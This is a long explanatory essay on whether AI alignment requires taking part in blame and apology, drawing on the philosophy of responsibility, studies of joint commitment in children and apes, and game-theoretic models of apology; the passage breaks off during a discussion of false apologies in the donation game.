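# Does AI alignment depend on shared practices of blame and apology?

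## The question and the argument behind it

An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct fit what people intend or may reasonably demand of it. Developers try to achieve this mainly by training, testing and monitoring their systems. People keep one another cooperative partly by blaming, excusing, apologising, making amends and forgiving. These practices belong to a relationship of mutual accountability, in which each party may demand good conduct of the other and must answer to the other's demands. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an AI system could ever be part of such a relationship. A further question is whether an AI system must take part in blame and apology to be aligned.

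### What blame and apology do between people

Sam agrees to drive his friend Ruth to the airport at five in the morning. He stays out late the night before and sleeps through his alarm, and Ruth misses her flight. She tells him he let her down. Sam says he is sorry, that he knew how much the trip mattered to her and that he put his own evening first. He pays for a new ticket. A few days later Ruth tells him the matter is settled, and the next time she needs a lift she asks him again.

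The agreement gave Ruth a claim on Sam. On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, they made a joint commitment, which neither could cancel alone. By blaming Sam, Ruth tells him that he has failed her and asks him for a reply. In his apology, he admits the wrong and does not explain it away. His payment covers part of her loss, and because it costs him something, it gives her some reason to think he means what he says. Once she forgives him, they can make plans again without dwelling on the missed flight.

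Michael McKenna, a philosopher of responsibility, treats an episode like this as a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises his theory this way: the wrongful act opens the conversation, someone addresses the wrongdoer by blaming them, and the wrongdoer then gives an account, for example by apologising. A person with badly impaired moral understanding will struggle to reply to blame. McKenna also holds that a sufficiently impaired person cannot even open the conversation, because nothing they do expresses the kind of will that blame responds to.

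### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Much of the modern philosophy of blame goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson asked whether blame and punishment would lose their justification if determinism were true, that is, if earlier events fixed everything people do. He began with the feelings of people who have dealings with each other, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt. These feelings, called the reactive attitudes, are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Someone who treads on another person's hand while trying to help may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident does not.

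People have these attitudes on their own behalf, as when Ruth resents Sam; on behalf of others, as when Ruth's friend is indignant at what Sam did; and towards themselves, as when Sam feels guilty. Strawson thought that in human beings the three go together. On his account, people who ask for forgiveness acknowledge that their attitude deserved resentment and disown that attitude for the future. Those who forgive them accept this disavowal and give up the resentment.

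Resentment can be out of place for two different reasons. If the police had closed the road to Ruth's house, or Ruth had told Sam the wrong day, Sam would have an excuse. Ruth would have no cause to resent this failure, but she would still regard him as someone she may expect things of. If Sam were six years old or in the grip of a delusion, the plea would concern Sam himself rather than the missed flight, and Ruth would suspend her reactive attitudes towards him more generally. Gary Watson later called this second kind of plea an exemption, and most writers on the subject have adopted the word. Strawson exempts people when something makes them unfit for ordinary adult relationships: they live in a fantasy, their behaviour makes no sense in terms of conscious purposes, or they have no moral sense and so never feel guilt.

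We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards a person we exempt. We see that person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. The attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. The opposite of the objective attitude is the participant attitude, which we take when we are involved in a relationship with someone. We can also take the objective attitude towards an ordinary adult, to escape the strain of involvement, to settle a policy or out of curiosity, but Strawson doubted that anyone could keep this up for long.

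People who blame an offender withdraw some of their goodwill, but Strawson held that they do so because they still see the offender as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. Exempting a person spares them blame but also takes away some of their standing in that community. Parents can neither hold a young child fully responsible nor fully exempt the child, who is not yet capable of the full range of moral feeling but is becoming so. As the child develops, Strawson wrote, "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances."

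### Three senses of responsibility

To call someone responsible may mean any of three things.

*Attributability* is the relation between an act and the character or values it expresses. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives the example of a considerate partner who snaps because of heavy stress at work. The outburst does not express the partner's values, so disdain for the partner's character would be a mistake, as it would not be if the same words came from settled contempt.

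*Answerability* means being open to requests for the reasons behind one's conduct, as distinct from being open to sanction for it. David Shoemaker, who separated three senses of responsibility, illustrated answerability with a married couple, George and Martha. Every year Martha hints at the anniversary present she would like, but George brings carnations, her least favourite flowers. Although she is disappointed in him and thinks less of his judgement, she does not try to punish him.

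*Accountability* means being open to sanction for flouting the demands that a relationship rests on. The sanction may be no more than openly expressed resentment. In Shoemaker's second story, Martha discovers that George has been having several affairs and attacks him with a golf club.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects this division and argues that George is responsible in the same way in both stories. In both, his conduct reflects his judgement of what matters, and Martha may ask him to justify it. Her reactions differ because the affair is a worse failure than the carnations. Smith points out that if Martha lost her temper over the flowers, nothing about George would have changed. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and accountability is answerability for violating an obligation to others. The dispute affects how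 much an AI system would need to qualify as accountable. On Smith's view it would need judgements of its own that it could be asked to defend, but on Shoemaker's view a system with such judgements might still fall short.

### Demands and threats

The other main part of the argument comes from Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher. Ruth could try to get Sam out of bed by warning him that she will tell all their friends if he fails to turn up, or by reminding him that he promised. The warning gives him a reason only if he minds what the friends think, while the reminder gives him a different kind of reason, which depends on Ruth being in a position to demand this of him and on his recognising that she is. Darwall, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls reasons of this second kind second-personal, because one person addresses them to another. They always involve accountability,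 so Sam must answer to Ruth in some way for how he responds to her demand, even if he turns out to have had good grounds for not meeting it.

This takes second-personal competence, the ability to make demands of others, judge which demands are warranted, and hold oneself to them. Fear of punishment is not enough, since a frightened person may obey without seeing that anyone had a right to ask. The standing to make demands is also mutual, so when Ruth holds Sam to his promise, she accepts that he may hold her to hers. Darwall builds a theory of morality on this relation and calls the theory "morality as equal accountability", according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*.

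### The accountability argument

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument about AI. It has four premises:

1. Human moral cooperation rests on mutual accountability.
2. Taking part in mutual accountability requires certain capacities, and something to lose.
3. AI systems lack these.
4. To be aligned, in the sense that matters, is to be a partner in moral cooperation.

The conclusion is that AI systems that cannot take part in mutual accountability cannot be aligned.

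This argument is a reconstruction. Strawson and Darwall wrote about human beings, and the writers who have since applied their ideas to AI mostly do not draw its conclusion. *AI and the Second-Person Standpoint*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, comes closest. It takes from Darwall the idea that morality requires mutual recognition, and adds that current AI cannot give it. But it ends by recommending that people keep human judgement at the centre of moral discussion and treat AI output as provisional. That advice is compatible with an AI system being well aligned as a tool.

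The premises depend on one another. Premise 4 makes alignment a matter of partnership, premise 1 is about what partnership among people rests on, and premises 2 and 3 rule out AI systems as partners. Because premise 1 covers only cooperation among people, a defender of the argument must add that cooperation between people and AI systems has to rest on the same thing. If engineers built a system with the missing capacities and something to lose, premise 3 would be false of that system, and the argument would give no reason to think it could not be aligned.

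### A strong and a weak reading

On the strong reading, taking part in mutual accountability is part of what alignment is. Suppose a system never harms anyone, does what people ask within reasonable limits and corrects its errors when someone points them out, but blame and apology mean nothing to it. A defender of the strong reading would call this system safe and useful but not aligned. On the weak reading, taking part is a useful means to alignment. The same system would then count as aligned, because it became aligned in another way, and "cannot be aligned" in the conclusion would weaken to something like "will be harder to align".

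Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about blame between people. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where punishment or reward will affect future conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records R. Jay Wallace's objection that such forward-looking accounts leave out the attitude central to blame, which looks back at the person who did wrong. Strawson had taken a position between the two. He agreed that blame and punishment regulate behaviour, and he thought it right to drop or change a practice that did not work. But he insisted that the practices also express how people regard one another, and that anyone who treats them purely as instruments misunderstands what they are. Someone who finds Schlick persuasive will probably prefer the weak reading. The strong reading draws on Strawson's thought, though he never applied it to machines.

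A recent proposal illustrates the weak reading. In *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue for building accountability into AI assistants to align them with the interests of users and society. The assistant would hold the *user* to account. For example, it might become less friendly towards an abusive user, refuse to help someone cheat in an exam, or try to talk a user out of planning an attack. The proposal doesn't require that the assistant itself be an appropriate target of blame.

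### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Premise 1 is largely a claim about how human cooperation works, and observation can test it. Experiments can show whether young children protest when a partner breaks an agreement, and whether apes do anything similar. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has built an account of human morality on such comparisons. Game models can show under what conditions blame and apology would keep cooperation going among parties who might otherwise cheat, but not whether human cooperation actually depends on them.

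The first half of premise 2, about capacities, is mostly a matter for philosophical argument. A well-known test case is Susan Wolf's JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be just like his father and is content with that. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold JoJo responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Other philosophers think that blame can be a legitimate protest even against someone like JoJo. If they are right, the list of required capacities is shorter than it seems. The second half, about having something to lose, can also be studied with models, since a game can include players whom no penalty affects.

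Premise 3 mixes facts about AI systems with a dispute over which facts matter. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework drawn from interviews, separates two claims that the premise combines. "Sanction incapacity" is the difficulty that nobody can meaningfully punish an algorithm, and "moral incapacity" is the difficulty that an AI agent cannot understand or take to heart the consequences of what it has done. A system might overcome one and not the other. The philosopher Tollon argues that AI is exempt from responsibility in all three senses, but he was writing in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, about the systems that then existed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models, on the grounds that people assess what the models produce while the models make no such assessments themselves. It also describes the opposing view that a system with sufficiently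 complex functional organisation could in principle be a moral agent.

On Watson's reading of Strawson, we understand what it is to be responsible through the practice of blaming, rather than blaming people because we have first established that they are responsible. Critics object that this would put any community's habits of blame beyond criticism. The disagreement affects what we can learn from studies of how people respond when an AI system wrongs them. These studies are evidence about whether the system is responsible if the practice of blame comes first, but only about how people feel if the facts about responsibility come first.

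The two readings differ over premise 4. The strong reading is a claim about what "aligned" should mean, so no experiment could establish it directly. The way to test it is to apply it to cases such as the blameless system that cannot apologise. The weak reading is a prediction that, other things being equal, AI systems that can take part in mutual accountability, or in some working imitation of it, will behave better towards people than systems that developers only train, test and monitor.

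## Joint commitment in children, apes and adults

If human moral cooperation rests on mutual accountability (premise 1), people should treat an agreement as giving each side a claim on the other, and signs of this should appear when children first begin to work together. Psychologists have looked for such signs in children aged two to five and have given chimpanzees similar tasks. Many of the experiments take their central idea, joint commitment, from Margaret Gilbert.

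### How people make and end a joint commitment

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to ask him why, tell him to walk on and rebuke him for stopping. A passer-by who sees him stop is not obviously in that position. Gilbert has used shared walks as a model of social life since *Walking Together* (1990).

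In Gilbert's view, Marta can call José to account because they have made a joint commitment. People make one when each openly shows that they are ready for it and both know that they have both done so. A brief exchange is enough. In Gilbert's example from *Joint Commitment* (2015), Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she replies "Yes! Let's". Nothing binds Bob until Lily answers, at which point the commitment binds them both at once.

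A personal decision binds less tightly than a joint commitment. Someone who decides to have lunch at a certain café and absent-mindedly walks the other way is making a mistake, but she is free to change her mind. One person can't cancel a joint commitment alone, because the parties made it together. If José announces that he is going home and Marta doesn't agree, he will be breaking a commitment that still stands. The commitment also stands if he gives up the plan in private. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* quotes Gilbert's example of a hiker, Ned, who has secretly decided not to go to the top of the hill. When a woman asks Ned and his companion how far they are going, the companion says that they intend to reach the top, and Gilbert thinks the companion is right.

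People can also agree on looser terms. Two acquaintances who start talking on Fifth Avenue may both understand that they are walking together only for as long as each wants to, in which case either can stop without asking.

Marta has the right to object because she helped to make the commitment, and so helped to settle what José ought to do. A robber who says "Give me your money!" has no standing to demand anything because he played no part in settling what his victim ought to do. This fits Darwall's contrast between demands and threats. Although Marta has the standing to rebuke José, she might do better to ask him whether anything is wrong.

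### Tomasello's account of where obligation comes from

In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello (2020) looks to evolution and child development to explain why people came to care about one another's rebukes, a question neither Gilbert nor Darwall sets out to answer.

Tomasello's account begins with early humans whose food supply changed, so that they had to forage together or starve. Everyone now needed good partners and had to seem like a good partner to others, which he calls partner choice. This gave people a strong reason to care about how others judged them, because anyone left without partners would die.

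People could also try to improve the partners they had, which he calls partner control. Other animals do this by punishing those who fail to cooperate. Humans began to protest, which gave the offender a chance to do better of their own accord. If the protest failed, the person who had protested could still look for another partner.

A selfish forager might give in to every protest out of fear, and Darwall would say that this forager had not recognised anyone's claim. Tomasello tries to explain how people come to recognise claims with the idea of a shared agent, a "we". Two people who hunt as a "we" see that both bring about the result, that they could swap roles, and that the same standard applies to whoever fills a role. They come to think of each other as equally deserving. When one protests, the other takes the complaint to come from the partnership they both set up, and accepts it as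 fair. Tomasello's shorthand for this is that "we" regulates "me". People who let a partner down feel guilt when they apply the same pressure to themselves.

The last step extends this from pairs to whole groups. On his account, human groups had grown so large by about 150,000 years ago that many members were strangers to one another, and the groups competed. People recognised members of their own group by their customs. These customs became norms, and people began to protest when anyone broke them, even if the breach did not harm the protester. New members came to see the norms as their own, as though they had helped to create them.

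Tomasello denies that tit-for-tat, in which each party does what the other did last time, could produce a sense of obligation. Nobody can observe the early foragers, so his evidence comes from living children and apes. If he is right, children should feel obliged first to the people they are working with and only later to their group, and apes should show no sense of obligation even when they work together.

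### Children whose partner breaks an agreement

To test whether an agreement matters to children, experimenters compare two situations that are as alike as possible, except that in one the child has agreed to play together.

In *Young children's understanding of joint commitments* (2009), Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An adult either got the child to agree to a game or joined in uninvited with whatever the child was doing, and then stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried to bring the adult back, or waited for her, significantly more often if they had agreed to play together. Two-year-olds behaved the same way in both situations.

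In a second study, of 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds, someone enticed each child away from an activity with an adult. Children who had agreed to play with the adult were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at her or handing her the toy. Later accounts, including Tomasello's, add that two-year-olds left without acknowledging it, but the study's abstract lists only three- and four-year-olds.

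Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, tested how a joint commitment changes the way children treat a partner. In the first of two studies, 18 three-year-olds agreed to do a puzzle with a large puppet, and 18 others did their own puzzle next to it. The puppet then stopped to pick up her cap on the way to fetch some blocks, knocked over a puzzle board, stole the last two pieces and was reluctant to do her part. At the end, the child could share out a reward. Children who had made the commitment were more likely to wait for the puppet, help her and take over her role. There was no clear difference in how often children told on her for cheating or shared the reward equally.

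A commitment can also help a young child resist temptation. *From what I want to do to what we decided to do* (Winter and Tomasello, 2024) summarises an experiment by Kachel and Tomasello in which an adult tried to lure three-year-olds away from a game with a partner by using an exciting toy. Children who had made a joint commitment resisted more often than those who had not.

In the airport example, Ruth blames Sam for oversleeping but would not have blamed him for a closed road. Three-year-olds make a similar distinction. *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment* (Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello, 2019) describes an experiment that the same researchers had published the year before. Pairs of three-year-olds agreed to do a task together, and the experimenters arranged for one of them to do it wrongly. If that child seemed to do it wrongly on purpose,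 the partner very often protested. If the child seemed not to know how the apparatus worked, the partner often explained it. When the apparatus broke by accident, the children did not protest.

The 2019 experiment tested whether children think a partner can properly get out of an agreement. It involved 144 children in a German city, half about three and a half years old and half about five and a half. Each child and a puppet agreed, with an "okay" and a high five, to get wooden beads out of a machine. One player had to push up a cylinder while the other took out the beads, so neither could do it alone. Once the child was holding up the cylinder, the puppet left in one of three ways.

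| How the puppet left | Younger children who protested | Older children who protested |
|---|---|---|
| Without a word | 83% | 42% |
| After saying that it had forgotten something and had to go | 38% | 17% |
| After saying the same and getting the child's permission | 8% | 8% |

When the puppet left without a word, children of both ages also waited longer for it to come back, and they were more likely to say it deserved a scolding and no prize. Gilbert's account predicts this pattern, since it holds that permission dissolves the commitment but mere notice does not.

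Two features of the experiment weaken that reading a little. The puppet gave a reason whenever it spoke, so some of the difference between the first two rows may come from the reason rather than the notice. Kachel and colleagues also left out six children who refused to let the puppet go. Counting them as protesters would raise the protest rate with permission from 8% to about 19%, compared with 27% when the puppet only gave notice.

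Tomasello emphasizes protests that appeal to a general standard, such as "One must pull on the rope", which he reports from the 2018 experiment. In the 2019 study, only two protests were of this kind. Most children said things like "No" or "But I can't do it alone", which show that they minded but not that they thought the puppet had broken a rule.

### Sharing, fairness and making amends

Working together also changes how children divide things. Hamann and colleagues (2011) had pairs of three-year-olds pull in rewards together, and arranged for one child to get more. According to Tomasello, the lucky child evened out the shares about three-quarters of the time. When the children had not worked together, the lucky child almost never did. Three-year-olds who can share however they like offer other children only about a quarter of what they have.

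Tomasello accepts that children could share more with a partner because working together makes them fonder of each other. But he argues that this extra sympathy cannot explain why the lucky children gave just enough to make the shares equal. It also does not explain why five-year-olds accept a smaller share without complaint if everyone agreed beforehand to roll a die for it, or why children appeal to what a partner must do when they protest.

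Tomasello finds evidence of guilt in experiments by Vaish and colleagues (2016). When young children had half-accidentally ruined something a playmate had made, they went to a lot of trouble to repair it, much as Sam pays for Ruth's new ticket.

### Keeping an agreement against one's own wishes

In most of these experiments, both partners wanted the same thing. Winter and Tomasello made the agreement conflict with what the child wanted. They tested 160 children in Leipzig, half aged three and half aged five. Each child chose between two kinds of sticker from a machine, then watched one or three other children on a laptop choose the other kind. The experimenter presented the video as a live call, but it was a recording.

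Only one marble was left to work the machine, and it would release enough stickers of one kind for everybody. The experimenter suggested going along with what the other children wanted. In half the sessions, the children on the screen agreed and so did the participant. In the other half, nobody agreed, and the experimenter shrugged and moved on. In both cases, she then left the participant alone with the marble.

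Five-year-olds were much more likely to choose the other children's stickers if they had agreed to. The agreement made no reliable difference for three-year-olds. The experimenters had rigged the machine to release the wrong stickers, so a child who broke the agreement ended up keeping it by accident. These children complained less about the mistake than children who had made the same choice without an agreement. They may have been relieved, or felt they had no right to complain.

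Winter and Tomasello suggest that three-year-olds lack the self-control to put a shared decision ahead of their own wishes, or that they see only what each child wants, while five-year-olds see what "we" have decided. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that children come to feel bound by agreements in stages. At three, they show this mainly in an activity that both children want to continue, and by five they can feel bound even when they would prefer something else.

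An adult arranged the agreement, however, and each participant knew that the other children would later receive their share of the stickers and find out which kind they had got. Some participants may have been protecting their reputation, which is how joint commitment began on Tomasello's account. The other children also depended on the participant for their stickers, and that may itself create a feeling of commitment. In *The Sense of Commitment*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) try to identify the minimum a situation must contain for people to feel committed, with or without an explicit promise.

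### How children respond to apologies

The experiments on joint commitment mostly end with the protest, but other researchers have studied what children think should happen next. Banerjee, Bennett and Luke (2010), whose work Kachel and colleagues summarise, found that children aged four to nine thought a wrongdoer deserved more punishment if he gave no account of his actions than if he made an excuse or apologised. According to *Children's Evaluations and Expectations of Forgiveness Following Second- and Third-Party Interventions*, Toda and colleagues found that children as young as four understand that accepting an apology can repair a damaged relationship.

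Researchers disagree about when children begin to consider a wrongdoer's intentions. *Inter-group trade-off between intentions and outcomes in children's forgiveness* cites one study in which five-year-olds, unlike four-year-olds, were more willing to accept an apology from someone who had meant well. In another study it cites, five-year-olds' forgiveness did not depend directly on whether the harm was intentional.

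McLaughlin, Marshall and McAuliffe (2024), in *Developing conceptions of forgiveness across the lifespan*, asked 544 children, adolescents and adults what they would expect to happen after forgiving a wrongdoer, punishing them or doing nothing. Even the youngest participants, who were five, expected better results from forgiveness than from punishment or doing nothing. Older participants were less hopeful about all three responses, especially punishment and doing nothing.

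By four or five, then, children understand much of the exchange between Ruth and Sam. But judging what an apology should achieve is easier than making or accepting one, so a child might understand the practice well before relying on it.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos in similar tasks

Some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups. Tomasello points out that they do not reproach a hunter who performs badly, and that hunter does not apologise or make excuses. He thinks they use one another as tools.

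Experiments similar to those with children give some support to this. Greenberg and colleagues (2010) had pairs of chimpanzees work together on a task in which one could get her reward halfway through. Tomasello (2022) reports in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that this chimpanzee almost always took her reward and left. Three-year-olds in a similar experiment kept working until their partner had a reward too.

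In another task, pairs of chimpanzees pulled in a board with food piled in the middle. The dominant animal usually took all of it, and after several trials the pair stopped cooperating. Three-year-olds divided the rewards roughly equally and kept cooperating. When experimenters copied the study of lucky children as closely as they could, chimpanzees let a partner take some of the extra food just as often whether or not the two had worked for it together.

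Warneken and colleagues (2006) compared 18-month-old children with human-raised chimpanzees. An adult played four cooperative games with each child and chimpanzee and stopped partway through for no reason. The children tried to get the adult to start again, while the chimpanzees ignored the adult and tried to reach the goal alone.

The evidence on bonobos is more mixed. In two studies, bonobos tried to get a human playmate to continue. But when experimenters gave two bonobos an object, each preferred to play with it alone, and neither tried to win back a partner who had lost interest. Tomasello has also given conflicting accounts of one result about chimpanzees that could get food either alone or with a partner. He wrote in a 2020 article that they mostly worked alone, but in a 2022 article that they chose each option equally often. In both articles, he reported that children prefer to work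 together.

Critics have asked whether such experiments give apes a fair chance. In *Response to commentators*, Tomasello (2018) replies to reviewers of his 2016 book on the evolution of morality. He accepts that nearly all the experiments involve food, which may make the animals less cooperative, and that most test only two animals at a time. In one experiment with larger groups, dominance and personal relationships still explained most of the chimpanzees' behavior. Two reviewers, van Schaik and Burkart, suggested that apes and humans differ more in what they want than in what they can understand. Tomasello concedes that they may be right, in which case the experiments may underestimate the apes.

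### Signals before and after ape play

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021) think that experimenters have been looking for the wrong thing. In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, they distinguish the feeling of obligation that a joint commitment produces from the process of making and ending one. Before people do something together, they usually look at each other, greet each other and settle what they are about to do. Before leaving, they say "okay" or "I really have to go", and then goodbye.

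Heesen and colleagues studied 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive chimpanzees and bonobos. Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before 90% of their interactions and at the end of 92%. For chimpanzees, the figures were 69% and 86%. These opening and closing phases lasted 11 to 17 seconds on average. Bonobos kept them shorter with close companions, much as people are less formal with friends, but chimpanzees did not. Heesen and colleagues conclude that the process of joint commitment was present in the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos.

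In one related study, experimenters interrupted bonobos by calling their names or making noises that suggested food was coming. Bonobos who had been grooming a partner were more likely to resume than those who had been grooming or playing alone. Tomasello replies that the bonobos may simply prefer company. The experiments with children rule out this explanation for the children's behaviour by comparing two social activities, only one of which began with an agreement. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, which reports that apes resume joint activities, acknowledges that its data alone cannot show what goes on in the animals' minds.

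Heesen and colleagues start from the view that only humans feel obliged to one another, so their findings fit Tomasello's theory on that point. But the findings weaken his case that the whole practice began with humans. The signs of commitment that would convince him include protest, apology and asking permission, and he admits that these will be hard to find in animals without language. Several of the child experiments depended on what the children said, so apes may fail to show obligation partly because the tests are hard to pass without language.

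The debate has continued. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) disputes, among other things, the view that the calls of hunting chimpanzees express only general excitement. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025) describes behaviour in chimpanzees and bonobos that may be an attempt to restart a game.

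### Whether these commitments are moral

Gilbert doubts that joint commitment can explain morality in the way Tomasello wants. Two people who agree to rob a bank have made a joint commitment, and each has the standing to rebuke the other for backing out, although neither should go through with it. She concludes in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that what the robbers owe each other does not seem to be a moral matter, except on a very broad view of what counts as moral. In a commentary on Tomasello's book, she also argued that people could understand that they are jointly committed without having any moral ideas.

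Tomasello calls this view "simply baffling". He argues that harm is central to morality, and that inviting someone to rely on you and then letting them down harms them. He also thinks that loyalty among thieves is a kind of morality, whatever outsiders think of the theft. Gilbert could reply to the first point that, on her account, Marta can rebuke José for stopping even if this does her no harm, so her standing to rebuke him cannot come from harm.

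The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a similar doubt about Tomasello's history, arguing that early humans could have cooperated in all the ways Tomasello describes without any ideas of desert or respect. Pettit suggested that moral language may have begun when older people taught children what the group required and used an impersonal "ought" to give their instructions more weight. Tomasello replies, following the psychologist Jean Piaget, that instructions from someone more powerful can produce only obedience. He thinks children learn what they owe one another by working things out with equals.

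The bank robbers show that a group can hold its members to account without being moral. This does not refute premise 1, since people may need mutual accountability for moral cooperation even if it also serves immoral ends. If Gilbert is right, a three-year-old's protest at a broken agreement shows that the agreement matters to her, but does not yet show that she has a moral view about it.

### Culture and caregiving

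Many of these experiments took place in German cities. Tomasello says his account of development cannot count as universal as long as detailed evidence comes only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

The research that does compare cultures suggests that young children everywhere share in similar ways and begin to diverge in middle childhood. In one study, children aged four to eleven from three societies, two of them small-scale African ones, differed in how much they based a person's share on the work that person had done. Tomasello thinks this fits his theory, because children start learning their group's norms only after the age of three. Differences before that age would count against the theory, but there is very little evidence either way, partly because toddlers in many small-scale societies are very shy with adults.

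Some commentators on the 2020 article object that people also have obligations without collaborating, and that caregiving may be one source of them. A parent owes care to a newborn, who cannot agree to anything or do a share of the work. Tomasello could reply that the baby belongs to the parent's group, and group membership is the second source of obligation on his account.

He reports some evidence that children connect obligation with groups. Rhodes (2012) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two made-up groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected members of a group not to harm one another but thought it less bad for them to harm outsiders. They didn't expect the same pattern for helping, which suggests that they were thinking about duties rather than kindness in general. In another study, children enforced conventions only on members of their own group, but they objected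 when anyone, including an outsider, harmed a member. They evidently thought that outsiders also had some duties towards the children's group.

The newborn is also a problem for premise 1. Relatives and neighbours can hold a neglectful parent to account, but the baby cannot, and the parent cannot demand anything of the baby. Some form of accountability may still support the parent's duty, but it is not mutual between parent and baby.

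### Cooperation without a sense of obligation

Chimpanzees cooperate without any clear sign that they feel obliged to. Tomasello describes experiments in which they opened a door to let in a partner when they needed one, and used past experience to choose the more effective of two partners. When two chimpanzees each needed a different tool, most of those who had both tools gave their partner the right one.

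Chimpanzees do worse when they need to plan together. In one experiment, two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared. They could get the bananas only by leaving the raisins and working together. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often, and they never called or gestured over it before leaving their raisins. Children in the same situation often did.

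Human cooperation, too, may depend less on obligation than Gilbert thinks. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together by intentions that depend on one another and fit into a common plan. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, he treats any obligations between the partners as separate from this explanation, because obligations may give the partners grounds for criticism but do not by themselves explain what they do.

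*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to Bratman, compares the two views by imagining creatures that work together for an owner. One kind can make joint commitments, knows it cannot cancel them alone, and expects rebukes if it breaks them. The other kind cooperates in the way Bratman describes. A character, Dee, thinks the first kind would be more reliable, but worries that its members would be unhappy and afraid of one another's rebukes.

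In his 2018 reply, Tomasello allows that someone could explain how human cooperation evolved without mentioning moral ideas. He argues only that these ideas did in fact play a part. The experiments with children support his account of how people come to feel that they owe one another something. They give some support to premise 1, which concerns human beings, but a defender of the accountability argument still has to show that people and AI systems could not cooperate well on some other basis.

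## Game models of how blame and apology sustain cooperation

The experiments with children don't show which parts of blame and apology keep people cooperating. Sam admits his fault, feels guilty and pays for Ruth's ticket, and any of these might be the part that matters. Researchers can separate them in game models, where the players are simple rules that feel nothing. If apology keeps these players cooperating, feeling cannot be the reason.

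### Why accidents ruin strict retaliation

Most of these models use some version of the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the donation game, two players each decide whether to help the other. A player who helps loses an amount c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. If both help, each earns b − c, and if neither does, each earns nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other player earns b. A player saves c by refusing to help, whatever the other player does. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting".

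If two players meet repeatedly, a player who defects now may lose the partner's help later. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A player using a harsher strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects in every later round.

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both work well until a player makes a mistake. Suppose each player defects by accident in 5% of rounds. Two grim-trigger players then have only a 36% chance of playing ten rounds without a mistake (0.95 to the power of 20), and the first mistake ends their cooperation. Under tit-for-tat, a mistake leads the players to take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) reports that tit-for-tat loses its advantage over constant defection once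 errors occur in more than about 1% of moves.

Players can escape these feuds without apologising. A more generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes overlooks a defection, while win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move worked well and otherwise switches. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) point out in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* that constant defectors can badly exploit win-stay, lose-shift, and that generous tit-for-tat can gradually give way to unconditional cooperators, who are easily exploited. An apology could do better by marking a defection as a mistake, provided that cheats cannot benefit from apologising too.

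### A model with commitments and apologies

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulates a population of 100 players. Each player follows a fixed strategy and plays the donation game with others, usually for about ten rounds. Players then tend to copy those who earned more, so successful strategies spread.

Before the first round, a player can propose that both cooperate throughout. Proposing costs an amount ε, which the players share if both propose. If one of them later defects, that player pays the other compensation, δ, and the commitment ends, though they can go on playing without it. In most of the simulations, b was 2, c was 1, ε was 0.25 and δ was 4.

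Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues first ran the model without apologies. The most successful players proposed commitments, cooperated until someone broke the commitment, and then defected in every remaining round. This policy, which the researchers call revenge, did better than going back to tit-for-tat or refusing to play on. It also raised cooperation to about 60%, higher than in a population that could not make commitments. But a single accident could still end a good partnership.

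An extension of the model lets a player who has defected apologise by paying the partner an amount γ. The partner then forgives the player, and the commitment continues. Whether this helps cooperation depends on the size of γ.

### The smallest apology that works

A false apologiser agrees to cooperate, defects in every round and apologises each time. Against a forgiving cooperator, this player gains b and loses γ by apologising, for a net payoff of b − γ a round. An honest player with the same partner gets b − c. Cheating therefore gives the higher payoff when γ is less than c. Because b is in both payoffs, making cooperation more valuable does not by itself deter this kind of cheating.

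The table shows what each player earns per round when b is 4 and c is 1, ignoring accidents and the cost of proposing.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest player with an honest partner | 3 | 3 |
| False apologiser with an honest partner | 3.5 | 2.5 |
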